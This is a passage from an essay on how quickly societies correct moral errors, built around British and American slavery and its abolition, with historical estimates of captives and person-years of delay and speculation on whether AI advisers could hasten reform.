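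In October 2025 the conservative American commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, joined many computer scientists in signing a statement on superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for it. Like Littlejohn, the signatories put the burden of proof on the innovator. But they were concerned with dangerous technology. The case of an AI that finds fault with an old norm is different, because keeping the norm may also be dangerous.

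### Customs that serve some people at others' expense

Slavery would have passed Chesterton's test at once, because its purpose was obvious in 1780. It produced sugar and made planters rich. Understanding a norm's purpose is therefore not enough to justify it, and we also have to ask whose purpose it serves.

This problem doesn't show in the cassava example, because a family that skips the processing falls ill itself. On a sugar plantation, the owner profited while the enslaved workers suffered. Henrich thinks people copy those who are successful and admired, and planters were both, so the process he credits with spreading good cooking could also spread slavery. He accepts that cultural learning can produce harmful practices. But slavery might have served slaveholding societies very well and still been wrong. According to the University of Notre Dame page, cultural evolution can select for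 practices that help a group survive without selecting for more moral ones. A custom's age is good evidence that it suits the people whose approval or survival it depends on. It is much weaker evidence that the custom suits people who cannot refuse, leave or complain, and weaker still that it suits animals.

Traditionalists can reply that they claimed only a presumption, which strong evidence can defeat. They can add that the weak often need custom more than the strong do. Burke spent years prosecuting Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, partly for violating Indian laws and customs. They can also say that slavery's opponents drew on tradition. Quakers and evangelical Christians, who led the British campaign, appealed to the belief that all people are children of one God.

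*A Sketch of a Negro Code* (Vantin, 2019) also describes a legal side to this reply. Medieval English jurists held that the law favours liberty. In 1569, a court declared England "too pure an Air" for slaves to breathe. William Blackstone, the most influential English legal writer of the eighteenth century, called slavery repugnant to reason and natural law. The abolitionist lawyer James Stephen could therefore present colonial slavery as newer than this legal tradition and established mostly "on the authority of custom alone".

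But slave owners had traditions too. In *Butts v. Penny* (1677), an English court treated enslaved Africans as merchandise because merchants usually bought and sold them. Colonial lawyers borrowed from Roman law, and English property law already gave owners wide authority over what they owned. Christian authority was also divided. Pope Nicholas V permitted the king of Portugal to enslave Muslims and pagans in 1452, and Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839. Tradition included good arguments against slavery, but it didn't settle which of its parts people should follow. Hayek, at least, should have welcomed an AI system that laid these conflicts out side by side, because it would be judging one inherited rule by others.

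### Burke's plan for ending slavery

Burke drafted his own plan, the *Sketch of the Negro Code*, around 1780, several years before the organised British campaign began. He sent it to Henry Dundas, the home secretary, in April 1792. It opens by saying that both the trade and slavery should end as soon as possible "without producing great inconveniences". Until then, Burke proposed to regulate them at every stage.

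- **Ships.** No captain could carry more than one adult for every ton and a half of the ship's size. Inspectors would check the food and water before departure.
- **The African coast.** Merchants could buy people only at licensed markets. They could not buy anyone who was over 35, who could read, who was more than three months pregnant, or whom a dealer had kidnapped.
- **The voyage.** Naval officers would inspect the ships, and a captain who lost no more than one captive in thirty would earn a bonus.
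- **The West Indies.** In each colony the attorney general would serve as a protector of the enslaved, with power to hear complaints and prosecute. Owners could not sell husbands and wives apart, take an enslaved person's property, or give more than thirteen blows for one offence without a magistrate's order.

An enslaved man could buy his freedom once he was 30, had three children born in marriage, and had a minister's certificate of good behaviour. Two magistrates set the price. He could buy his wife and children at half their market value. The protector could also buy freedom for people with exceptional skills. But the protector could have a free black person sold back into slavery after two convictions for offences such as idleness or vagrancy, if two magistrates agreed.

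Burke explained his caution in the covering letter. Considering the trade by itself, he would have preferred to abolish it outright, but he believed planters would find some means of supply as long as slavery lasted, and that a legal trade officials could inspect was better than an illegal one they could not. He also thought slavery had left its victims unprepared for freedom, and he trusted religion, far more than all his regulations, to prepare them. His argument about preparation has aged very badly, because it used the damage slavery did to people as a reason to keep them enslaved.

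Burke criticized grand schemes, but his own plan was remarkably elaborate, with 42 clauses on the West Indies alone. He had no custom to build on, and he admitted that "Every thing must be the creature of power". He was also inconsistent about gradualism. *Edmund Burke* recounts that he backed motions to abolish the slave trade altogether in 1789 and 1791, then returned to his plan when the gradualists seemed to be winning. According to Smith, in *Edmund Burke's Negro Code*, nobody introduced the plan in Parliament, and it remained unpublished until fifteen years after his death. Vantin reports that William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, thought it too mild. Scholars still disagree about whether Burke opposed slavery or had accepted it.

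In 1792 Henry Dundas persuaded the House of Commons to favour gradual abolition of the slave trade. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls him a "Great Delayer". Arniston House's *Henry Dundas and Abolition* (2021), a defence from the Dundas family's ancestral home, points out that traders carried on illegally for two decades after Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Burke had predicted much the same. The illegal trade shows that a ban needs enforcement, but not that waiting would have made enforcement easier.

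Burke's plan shows that a traditionalist could recognise a grave moral error earlier than most of his contemporaries. But it was a one-sided safeguard, because its caution protected planters and the sugar trade from sudden change while enslaved people suffered for every year it took. Burke set no date for the end of slavery, and a man who had no children or could not save the money might never qualify to buy his freedom. Burke knew that the planters would not reform themselves. He dismissed the measures of the West Indian assemblies as "arrant trifling" because they included no means of enforcement.

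## The case that power, not ignorance, keeps bad norms alive

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that people like the West Indian planters seldom reform themselves because power over others distorts the moral judgement of those who hold it. In her view, arguments rarely correct the distortion, and the people under that power usually have to resist before the powerful listen. If she is right, a practice might continue for decades even after an AI system had shown beyond reasonable doubt that it was wrong.

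### How power distorts moral judgement

Anderson is concerned with the part of morality that covers what people owe each other. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says its principles are those everyone could agree to live by. Philosophers can't work these out alone, because they don't know what other people can accept.

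Someone who can enforce her wishes without answering to anybody has trouble distinguishing what she wants from what is right. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam describes the mechanism, which Anderson takes from the American philosopher John Dewey. When a principle would require such a person to give something up, she distorts the principle or the facts until her duty becomes lighter or disappears, often without noticing. Anderson thinks powerful groups do the same.

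Anderson's main example is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery. He accepted that it violated universal human rights, yet he wanted most enslaved people to wait decades for their freedom. He imagined that if they were freed at once, they would form mobs and take revenge, and the plantation economy would collapse. But he wanted women to have their rights immediately. Anderson takes the contrast as evidence of bias. Condorcet could have answered that freeing slaves carried risks that giving women the vote did not. But he also thought that the masters, who had raped and murdered the people they owned, could teach them to use freedom responsibly, which is hard to explain except by bias.

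### Why argument rarely corrects it

Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, describes how white American abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Slavery's defenders accepted both principles but denied that either ruled out slavery. Asking an owner to imagine himself as a slave also failed, since he could reply that he would then want a kind master. Looking for the most coherent set of moral beliefs did not help either, because many abolitionists shared their opponents' views about race, authority and the Bible, and someone who started from those views could defend slavery without contradicting himself. An AI tool that searches for contradictions, like the one Clay and Ontiveros propose, would have the same difficulty.

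Facts did not settle the debate over slavery. Slave owners wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than northern wage workers, whom employers laid off in recessions. Anderson points out that enslaved people kept escaping to the north while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved, which people could observe without AI.

Anderson thinks talking can help, and in *Can We Talk?* (2022) she looks for ways to voice a moral concern so that people who fear blame can come to share it. But her point about slavery is that talk seldom moves people who can ignore it and carry on as before.

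### Contention and experiments in living

She argues that *contention* does move them. People contend when they complain about a rule, demand a change, and disrupt the routines that depend on it. Enslaved people walked off plantations without passes, broke tools, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs. In the French Caribbean and the American South, authorities responded to unrest by granting some rights, such as free Saturday afternoons and a way to make formal complaints about masters. During the civil rights movement, southern officials were willing to discuss segregation indefinitely, but boycotts and blocked streets forced them to negotiate.

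Contention also informs people. White abolitionists tended to think they owed slaves pity and protection. Black abolitionists corrected them and demanded full political and legal rights. Anderson compares this with a placebo-controlled trial, which removes a known source of bias without guaranteeing a true result. On the same grounds, Anderson (2023) argues in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* that people can recognise moral progress without assuming in advance which norms are right, by asking whether the change came from a process that reduces bias or tests norms in practice.

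The test in practice is an *experiment in living*, a phrase from John Stuart Mill. People try a new social arrangement and judge it by how those affected fare and what they say about it. Anderson prefers this to thought experiments because people often regret even decisions made carefully with all the information they could get. Imagining a decision, which she calls simulated deliberation, should be less reliable still. It also matters who judges the results. After slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each tried forms of free labour. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) finds that freed people disputed the terms and won more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them.

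An AI forecast of life under a new norm would be a well-informed kind of simulated deliberation. On Anderson's view, it could help a society choose which experiments in living to try, but could not replace them. Her method has its own limit, because these experiments can miss harms that take years to appear. A mother who stops soaking cassava roots is running such an experiment, and for years her family will report that it is going well.

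### Not wanting to know

In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Michele Moody-Adams (1999), a philosopher at Columbia University, blames the moral errors of past societies on *affected ignorance*, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know, rather than on a lack of the right moral ideas. In one of her examples, a mother never asks how her son can afford his expensive presents, because she might learn that he deals drugs. In another, the head of a bank refuses to hear how it makes its profits. A slave owner likewise had every opportunity to notice that his slaves were suffering, but he also had good reasons not to look.

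Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, objects that this account does not fit Aristotle. As a privileged free man, Aristotle had much to gain from leaving slavery unexamined, but he examined it, knew of ethical objections, and still concluded that some slavery was natural. Benson suggests that he may have been unable to see the truth, because oppression hides the evidence that it is wrong. An aristocrat who never worked beside slaves saw little of what they could do. *Knowing Better* takes the intermediate position that much motivated ignorance is not willed at all, although it still benefits some people at the expense of others.

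An AI system could do more about Aristotle's ignorance than about the mother's, because it might have shown him the evidence that his social position hid, while she would not ask it the question. Evidence that is easy to get would at least make affected ignorance harder to excuse. A clothing company can now say that it cannot trace every farm that grows its cotton. If an AI system could do that in an afternoon, the company would have to explain why it had not asked. But customers could still avoid knowing by telling their own AI assistants not to mention cotton farms.

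### When people already know

Agnes Tam thinks that Anderson has missed a different obstacle. People may know that a practice is wrong and keep it up because their group expects it of them. Many parents in imperial China knew that binding their daughters' feet was cruel, and the practice was even illegal. They did it anyway because small feet stood for beauty, chastity and wealth, and good parents were expected to bind them. In the segregated American South, some restaurants and hotels turned away black customers because other white people expected it, although they would have earned more by serving everyone. Some of these businesses later lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade them to discriminate.

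Tam explains British abolition in the same way. She argues that the public already knew slavery was evil but took pride in the nation's trade and prosperity. Quakers had objected for years, but other Britons ridiculed them as outsiders. In her account, the campaign that began in 1787 succeeded because its members spoke as fellow Britons and argued that British freedom meant freedom from arbitrary power, not freedom to trade in people. But she also quotes Robert Bisset, a Scottish writer, who reported in 1805 that the whole nation had once agreed on the need for slavery and that no friend of English liberty had questioned its justice. His report seems to fit a mistaken belief better than her claim that the public knew slavery was evil.

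If Tam is right about some norms, detecting the errors in those norms won't help, because people have already detected them. An AI adviser would also be more of an outsider than any Quaker. But it might still be useful if it could show people how many others privately agree with them. For example, a hotel owner who wants to serve everyone has less to fear once he learns that half the owners in town want the same.

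### Few cases, and victims who cannot protest

Anderson bases a very general theory mainly on the end of slavery, with some support from the civil rights movement. The reformers eventually won in these cases, and a fair test would also include revolts that failed. Tam points out that enslaved people have rebelled throughout history, so rebellion alone cannot explain why abolition came when it did. *The dynamics of moral progress* gives most of the credit to changes in the social, economic and epistemic conditions under which people make moral judgements. Anderson can reply that her cases come from several quite different countries. They make it plausible that contention often helps, but they do not establish her 2015 claim that the oppressed *must* take part in it.

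Protest can serve bad causes too. Moody-Adams observes in *Making Space for Justice* that regressive movements often begin as a backlash against progressive ones. Anderson would say that only protests by people under someone else's power count, but opponents usually disagree about who those people are. In the abortion dispute, for example, both sides think they are defending the powerless.

The strongest objection is that some victims, such as animals, small children and people not yet born, cannot organise resistance. If moral errors ended only when the victims resisted, nobody could correct errors about these groups. Yet many countries have laws against animal cruelty and child labour.

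Anderson could answer that her theory covers only what people owe each other. That would keep it consistent but leave out the treatment of farm animals, which may be among the worst errors of the present. She would do better to rely on the weaker claim in her 2014 lecture, that bias is *more likely* to be corrected when everyone affected takes part. That claim allows others to speak for those who cannot, though they will make more mistakes, as the white abolitionists did when they offered pity instead of rights. Tam's account is encouraging here, since most campaigners against the British slave trade were white Britons speaking for someone else. The Sentience Institute, a research group, has studied the same campaign for lessons that might help the movement against animal farming.

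Anderson also counts running away as evidence, and animals can run away. A hen that leaves her cage whenever someone opens it is rejecting the cage in much the same sense, although she can't disrupt the egg business. Future people can't even run away, so anyone looking for errors in how we treat them has only forecasts and argument. AI systems that are good at both might help more with these errors than with any others.

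### If the delay comes after detection

Suppose that detection accounts for 20 per cent of the delay in correcting a bad norm, and overcoming resistance accounts for the rest. An AI system that makes detection ten times faster would shorten the delay by 18 per cent. If detection accounts for 80 per cent, the same system would shorten it by 72 per cent. These figures assume that overcoming resistance takes as long as before. Better evidence could speed it up by winning allies, or people who benefit from the norm could use the warning to prepare their defence.

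Anderson says that people can shut out criticism if they can still act with impunity, and the user of an AI moral adviser can close the program. AI could even weaken forms of contention such as strikes, which work because employers need workers. An owner whose machines do the work can wait out a strike.

Torges (2026) argues in *How long is the long reflection?* that part of the delay comes from how people change their values. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what it values. The philosopher Will MacAskill suggested in 2018 that it might take 10 billion people 10,000 years, and according to Torges some thinkers now believe that AI could reduce it to weeks or months. He replies that they confuse *learning*, which means acquiring more accurate beliefs, with *becoming*, which means changing what one values and how one decides. He thinks AI can speed up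 learning enormously, but that becoming takes experience and practice on the timescale of a human life.

Suppose an AI system simulates a man's future and predicts that he would give up his wish for revenge if he grew wiser. He still wants revenge, because learning of the prediction has not made him wiser. Torges argues that the man could also let an AI decide for him, but he would first have to choose between one that follows his present values and one that follows the values he would come to have. Torges concedes that AI could speed up the discovery of moral facts, if there are any and people care enough to look.

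He is probably right that nobody acquires new values by reading a prediction. But in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot shifted moral judgements within days, so at least some changes seem to take less than a lifetime. A society can also end a practice before everyone agrees that it is wrong. Governments freed slaves even though many slave owners never changed their minds.

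Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They are writing about technology in general, not moral reform, and their example is medicine. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They want people to start their analysis from such bottlenecks and ask whether trials could be quicker. But part of the wait has a purpose, because some side effects take years to appear, as do some effects of experiments in living.

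Their advice applies well to moral reform. Even if no evidence would have made the minister in the care-home example act sooner, an AI system could have shortened the six years of weak enforcement after the ban. It could have read the night logs and identified the homes where no resident ever seemed to leave her room, so that inspectors could visit those first.

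## How long abolition took and what the delay cost

People who want societies to correct moral errors faster often cite slavery, because it took so long to abolish. How long it took depends on when the argument against it began. A few critics condemned slavery centuries before anyone organised against it, and enslaved people had been escaping and rebelling all along.

### From the first critics to the last emancipation

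Around 380, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, preached that nobody can own a human being, because God made humans in his own image and no price could match that. No campaign followed, and for more than a thousand years critics mostly objected to the enslavement of particular groups. In the mid-sixteenth century, for example, the Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Crown's right to enslave the Native Americans it had conquered, as Christopher Leslie Brown, a Columbia University historian of British abolitionism, notes in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Islamic revivals in West Africa likewise tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders, without opposing slavery as such.

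Wider objections appeared among English-speaking Protestants in the late seventeenth century. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) mentions a Quaker missionary who spoke against slavery in 1676 and an Anglican clergyman who published a treatise in 1680. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest based on the Golden Rule, arguing that people had no more right to enslave black people than white people. *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) calls it the world's first unreserved denunciation of slavery, though this description overlooks Gregory. The four Quakers sent the protest up through the Quaker meetings, which shelved it.

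Most people could still dismiss such critics as cranks. When the New England judge Samuel Sewall published an antislavery pamphlet in 1700, some of his contemporaries may have doubted his sanity. In the 1730s the Quaker Benjamin Lay burst into a meeting dressed as a soldier and stabbed a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice. But the Quakers slowly turned against slavery. In 1758 their yearly meeting in Philadelphia began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and by the 1770s Quakers could expel anyone who kept them. According to Brown, they were at first trying to restore their own religious identity and had no plan to change the law.

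After that the main dates are these:

- 1772: In Somerset's case, an English court rules that a master cannot force James Somerset, whom he had enslaved, out of the country. Many people take this to mean that nobody can be a slave in England.
- 1787: Campaigners in London form a committee to abolish the slave trade.
- 1807: Parliament bans the British slave trade.
- 1833: Parliament votes to end slavery in most of the empire, though most of the people it frees must go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.
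- 1865: The United States abolishes slavery by constitutional amendment.
- 1888: Brazil becomes the last country in the Americas to abolish it, two years after Spain did so in Cuba.

A bad forecast partly caused the 26-year gap between the two British acts. Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the campaigners expected slavery to decline steadily once planters could no longer buy people from Africa. When it didn't, they asked for a register of enslaved people, to catch smuggling, and then for milder treatment. They turned to emancipation only after the planters had refused to cooperate, and even then they first asked for gradual emancipation.

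### When did the delay begin?

The possible starting dates give very different delays, in years.

| Starting date | British trade ban (1807) | British emancipation act (1833) | US abolition (1865) | Brazilian abolition (1888) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory's sermon (about 380) | about 1,430 | about 1,450 | about 1,490 | about 1,510 |
| Germantown protest (1688) | 119 | 145 | 177 | 200 |
| Quaker discipline (1758) | 49 | 75 | 107 | 130 |
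| London committee (1787) | 20 | 46 | 78 | 101 |

A delay starts with a sustained public argument. Nobody continued Gregory's argument, and the Germantown protest hardly reached the public. The Quaker debate of the 1750s was sustained but took place mostly among Quakers. For Britain, 1787 is therefore the most reasonable start, which makes the delay 46 years, or 51 if it runs to the end of the apprenticeships. In the northern American colonies, people began to organise against slavery in the 1770s, so the American delay was about 90 years.

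The length of a country's antislavery campaign can be a misleading measure of how quickly it corrected its error. Brazil's national antislavery society dates from 1880, only eight years before abolition, so by this measure Brazil was faster than Britain or the United States. But its organised campaign started late, and it kept people enslaved for longer than either country. As with the care homes, what mattered to the victims was when the practice ended.

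If running away is a kind of argument, as Anderson thinks, then abolition might have started much earlier. Enslaved people could not petition a parliament or publish a pamphlet, but they showed their opposition to slavery from the beginning.

### Captives and deaths

The number of people slavery harmed after each date is easier to estimate. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database historians built from shipping records, estimates that traders put 12,521,337 people on ships in Africa between 1501 and 1866. It breaks the total down into 25-year periods. The figures below assume that captives left at an even rate within each period, except that all the captives on British ships in 1801–1825 left before the end of 1807. The death figures come from applying the yearly death rates in Statista's *Estimated share of African slaves who did not survive the Middle Passage*, which draws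 on the same database.

| After the end of | Captives embarked | Share of the whole trade | Deaths on the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 10.7 million | 86% | 1.4 million |
| 1772 | 6.1 million | 49% | 740,000 |
| 1787 | 4.9 million | 39% | 610,000 |
| 1807 | 3.1 million | 25% | 420,000 |

About half of all the captives left Africa after the Somerset ruling, and a quarter left after Britain had banned its own trade. The trade was growing at the same time as the argument against it. *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* (Eltis 2007) shows the yearly number of captives rising from 30,000 in the 1690s to 85,000 in the 1790s. The number was still above 80,000 in the 1820s, after the British, Americans, Danes and Dutch had all left the trade.

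All these numbers are estimates, and historians are still revising them. David Eltis, one of the database's editors, told 15 Minute History that the overall total might rise to 13 million. *The Annual Volume and Regional Distribution of the British Slave Trade, 1780–1807* (Behrendt, 1997) cites an earlier calculation by David Richardson that British ships took on 3,052,509 captives between 1698 and 1807, about 7 per cent more than the database gives for the same years. The death figures cover only deaths at sea. An unknown number of people died resisting capture or waiting for a ship, and according to Ryrie at least as many died within a year of arriving as had died on the voyage.

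### Person-years in the United States

The number of captives shipped across the Atlantic is a poor measure of the harm done by delay in the United States, which received only about 5 per cent of the captives who reached the Americas. Most people enslaved in the country in the nineteenth century had been born there. A better unit is the *person-year*, one person enslaved for one year.

The US Census Bureau's *United States* (2002) gives the number of enslaved people at each ten-yearly census, from 697,681 in 1790 to 3,953,760 in 1860. The trapezoid rule turns these counts into person-years. For each decade, take the average of the counts at its start and end and multiply by ten. In the 1790s, for example, the average of 697,681 and 893,602 is about 796,000, which makes 8 million person-years. Adding up all seven decades gives:

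10 × [½(697,681 + 3,953,760) + 893,602 + 1,191,362 + 1,538,022 + 2,009,043 + 2,487,355 + 3,204,313] = 136,494,175

The rule assumes that the population grew by the same number of people each year between censuses. If it grew by a steady percentage, the total would be about half a per cent lower, so 136 million is a fair round figure.

Later decades added far more person-years of slavery than earlier ones. The 1850s alone contributed 35.8 million, more than a quarter of the total and over four times as many as the 1790s. By 1860, each further year added nearly 4 million. Ending slavery in 1850 would therefore have spared people much more than suspending it from 1790 to 1800, although each would have removed ten years.

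This sum leaves out everyone enslaved before 1790 or after 1860. It counts a year of domestic service the same as a year in a rice swamp, and it doesn't account for rape, whipping or the sale of a child. It also doesn't account for what would have replaced slavery. Freed people after 1865 often faced violence and other kinds of forced labour, so earlier abolition would not have turned every one of those years into a year of real freedom.

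A worse problem with comparing countries by person-years is that people who die young add fewer of them, so a system that works people to death faster gets a lower total. On the sugar plantations, deaths usually outnumbered births, and owners bought new captives to replace the dead. Counting person-years without also counting deaths would make those plantations look less harmful, per captive, than they were.

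### Dundas and the word "gradually"

The best-known dispute over who caused the delay is about the word "gradually". In 1791 the House of Commons heavily defeated William Wilberforce's proposal to abolish the slave trade. When Wilberforce tried again in April 1792, Henry Dundas moved to insert "gradually" into the motion, and the amended version passed by 230 votes to 85. Ryrie reports the vote without mentioning the amendment, which makes the Commons sound bolder than it was.

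Dundas at first gave no date for ending the slave trade. Later that month he proposed 1 January 1800, and the Commons brought the date forward to 1 January 1796. But the House of Lords postponed the question, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

Again assuming an even rate, British ships carried roughly 545,000 captives between the vote and the end of 1807. This estimate is probably a little low, since the trade as a whole was busier in the 1790s than in the preceding years. About 110,000 of the captives left Africa before January 1796, when the gradual plan would still have allowed the trade. The other 435,000 left after the date the Commons had wanted it to stop.

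A plaque that Edinburgh's council approved in 2021 for the Dundas monument there described the enslavement of over 500,000 people as "a consequence of Henry Dundas's actions". Mullen, who argues that Dundas's amendment delayed abolition from 1792 to 1807, says that historians of slavery are unequivocal about his role in the delay and that only some biographers have been kinder. The City of Toronto's *Recognition Review Historical Research* (2021), written while the city was considering whether to rename Dundas Street, largely agreed, finding the consequences of his actions clear whether he was a cynic or a pragmatist.

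The historian McCarthy (2023) denies that scholars agree about this. She points out in The Herald that Wilberforce's second motion was also about to fail, and that Dundas's version was the first abolition motion to pass the Commons. In The Spectator, she quotes the historian Guy Rowlands, who thinks it "egregiously unfair" to blame Dundas alone. The Henry Dundas Committee for Public Education on Historic Scotland, a group that defends his reputation, lists other causes of the delay, including war with France, opposition in the Lords and the king's refusal to support abolition.

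The plaque overstated the amendment's effect. The House of Lords would not agree to end the trade in four years' time, so it is very unlikely that it would have agreed to end it immediately. The amendment alone is therefore a poor explanation for the 435,000 people whom British ships carried after the deadline. It explains the 110,000 carried before it only if an immediate ban could have become law in 1792.

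Mullen has a better case about what Dundas did next. Dundas held high office for most of the following thirteen years and could have pressed the Lords to pass at least his own plan. The timing of the compromise also mattered. Ryrie calls 1792 the high-water mark of the early campaign. Soon after, fear of the French Revolution and reports of atrocities in the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) made abolition look naive or dangerous. Asking for four more years risked facing a worse political climate at the end of them, and the climate did become much worse.

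### What gradual laws cost

Another drawback of gradual abolition was that it gave traders time to stock up before the deadline. Denmark outlawed its slave trade in 1792 but allowed ten years for it to end, and Danish slaveholders imported record numbers of people during that decade. Brazil agreed in a treaty with Britain to end its trade in March 1830, and according to SlaveVoyages, that trade reached its height from 1828. British merchants would have had the same incentive to stock up if the Lords had agreed to the 1796 deadline.

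Laws that ended slavery gradually put most of the delay on people who were already enslaved. Pennsylvania's act of 1780 freed nobody immediately, and anyone already enslaved could remain so for life. Children born to enslaved mothers after the act were not slaves, but they had to serve the mother's owner until they were 28. A girl born a month before the act might die a slave in the 1840s, while her sister, born in 1781, would have to work without wages until 1809.

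Slavery ended slowly under the act. Teaching American History's *Number of Slaves in the Territory Enumerated 1790 to 1850* gives census counts for Pennsylvania of 3,707 enslaved people in 1790, 795 in 1810 and 64 in 1840, sixty years after the act passed. Applying the trapezoid rule to the census counts gives about 50,000 person-years of slavery from 1790 to 1840 in a state that had already decided slavery was wrong. This estimate excludes the years that the children served. The counts are not fully reliable, since they rise from 211 in 1820 to 403 in 1830, which the law should have made almost impossible.

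New York also began with a gradual law, but later set a date in 1827 for freeing everyone still enslaved, and its enslaved population fell from 10,088 in 1820 to 75 in 1830. New Jersey set no such date and still had 236 enslaved people in 1850. In Massachusetts, court rulings in the early 1780s ended slavery without a transition, and the 1790 census found no slaves there. Massachusetts shows that enslaved people could be freed at once without the disorder that gradualists like Condorcet predicted, though it doesn't prove that New York could have done the same, because slavery mattered more to New York's economy.

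Brazil passed its own law of this kind in 1871, and it did even less for the people it was supposed to free. It gave enslaved parents nothing and made their children born from then on free in name only. The mother's owner kept each child until the age of eight and could then either hand the child to the state for a payment or use the child's labour until the age of 21. When Brazil abolished slavery in May 1888, the oldest of these children were 16, so none of those kept by owners had reached the age of release. Brazil counted about 1.5 million enslaved people in 1872 and a little over 700,000 in 1887. If the number fell steadily, that amounts to about 17 million person-years of slavery between those dates.

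Some gradual abolition laws may have been the strongest that could pass, as McCarthy argues in defending Dundas. But owners lost little under these laws because they kept the adults they already enslaved, and the people harmed by the delay had no vote on the compromise.

### Could abolition have come sooner, or never?

Traders shipped 10.7 million people into slavery after 1688, but this was a cost of slow correction only if something could have stopped the trade sooner. Brown doubts that good arguments were enough. He thinks there is a wide gap between believing a practice is wrong and acting on that belief, and that abolition had to look useful to important people before it could happen.

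On his account, several unusual conditions came together in the eighteenth century. Quakers had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, and they distrusted violence and wealth. Many lived in Pennsylvania and its neighbours, where slavery was common enough to be visible but not so important that questioning it threatened the whole society. Barbados had Quakers too, but its economy depended on sugar and slaves, and opponents quickly silenced the few Quakers there who criticised slavery.

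Before the American Revolution, Brown says, nearly everyone with power in the British Empire benefited from slavery and had reason to keep quiet about it. Once Britain and the colonies quarrelled, each side began blaming the other for slavery, and the subject became political. Brown thinks that without the Revolution, the colonists would have furiously resisted any attempt by London to regulate slaveholding, as they had resisted its policy on tea. Some northern colonies, Massachusetts in particular, might still have acted against slavery on their own.

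If he is right, a better pamphlet in 1700 would probably have changed little. The Germantown Quakers already had a good argument, and they couldn't get their own yearly meeting to adopt it. An earlier British ban is easier to imagine after 1787, when a movement existed and the Commons voted for a date to end the trade. Even then, foreign ships might have carried some of the 435,000 people whom British ships would not have carried.

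Brown also thinks abolition could have come much later. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he declines to call the outcome unlikely, but says that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force.

That last claim goes too far. The people of Saint-Domingue freed themselves by revolution in the 1790s, Vermont banned slavery in its constitution of 1777, and Denmark passed a law against the slave trade fifteen years before Britain did. But slavery was a small part of the economy in Vermont and Denmark. The Netherlands is better evidence for Brown's view. It was rich, Protestant and commercial, like Britain, but it had almost no abolitionist movement and kept slavery until 1863.

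Economic change was not ending the slave trade by itself, either. Eltis points out that governments suppressed the trade while slave prices were rising to record levels, which means buyers wanted more captives than they could get. By the 1840s Britain was using a tenth of its naval resources to stop the trade. Eltis suggests that without such efforts, most of the millions who crossed the Atlantic between 1820 and 1920 might have been enslaved Africans instead of European migrants. Brown knows of no slave traders or slaveholding society that simply decided to stop.

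We can't test how long slavery would have lasted under different circumstances, but the possibility that it might have lasted longer matters as much to estimates of the harm from slow correction as the possibility that it might have ended sooner. Another thirty years of American slavery at its 1860 size would have added nearly 120 million person-years, almost as many as the previous seventy years had produced. A traditionalist who advises waiting can reasonably say that some reforms go better when people have had time to prepare. The history of abolition gives much less support to the hope that a grave moral error will eventually end even if nobody forces a change.

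## Whether past errors lasted through ignorance or interest

Better evidence could have ended slavery sooner only if a lack of evidence helped to keep it going. Krister Bykvist, Toby Ord and William MacAskill write in their book *Moral Uncertainty* that every past generation committed terrible wrongs "on the basis of false moral views", though they add that the self-interest of the powerful also drove them. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this as too comfortable. The Indian emperor Ashoka forbade the slaughter of animals in the third century BC, yet people later invented factory farming. The essay raises the worry that humanity "just regularly and knowingly does the wrong thing".

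The two explanations make different predictions. If ignorance kept a practice going, people should change it fairly soon after good evidence reaches them, even if power has not shifted. If interest kept it going, those who profit should dispute or suppress the evidence, and the practice should end only after they lose power or someone pays them to give it up. A mixture is also possible. One reader of the essay replied that economic conditions limit which moral views people can realistically act on, but that their beliefs still matter within those limits.

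### Parliament hears the evidence

British abolition is a good test, because the campaigners set out to supply evidence and Parliament spent three years hearing it. *Barbarities in the West Indias*, a commentary on a 1791 cartoon, describes how Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's main investigator, collected testimony from sailors, ships' doctors and former slaves. In 1788 a committee of the Privy Council, the king's official advisers, opened an inquiry. In *The History of the Rise, Progress, and Accomplishment of the Abolition*, Clarkson recalls struggling to find willing witnesses and says the committee left many of the abolitionists' witnesses unexamined. It did inspect his collection of African goods, which he used to argue that Britain could trade with Africa in goods instead of people.

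The committee reported in 1789. Opponents of abolition then persuaded the House of Commons to hear witnesses for itself, which took two more years. In 1791 the Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88, a count given in Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. According to The Peel Web's *Debates on the slave trade*, the early campaign achieved only some regulation of conditions on British slave ships.

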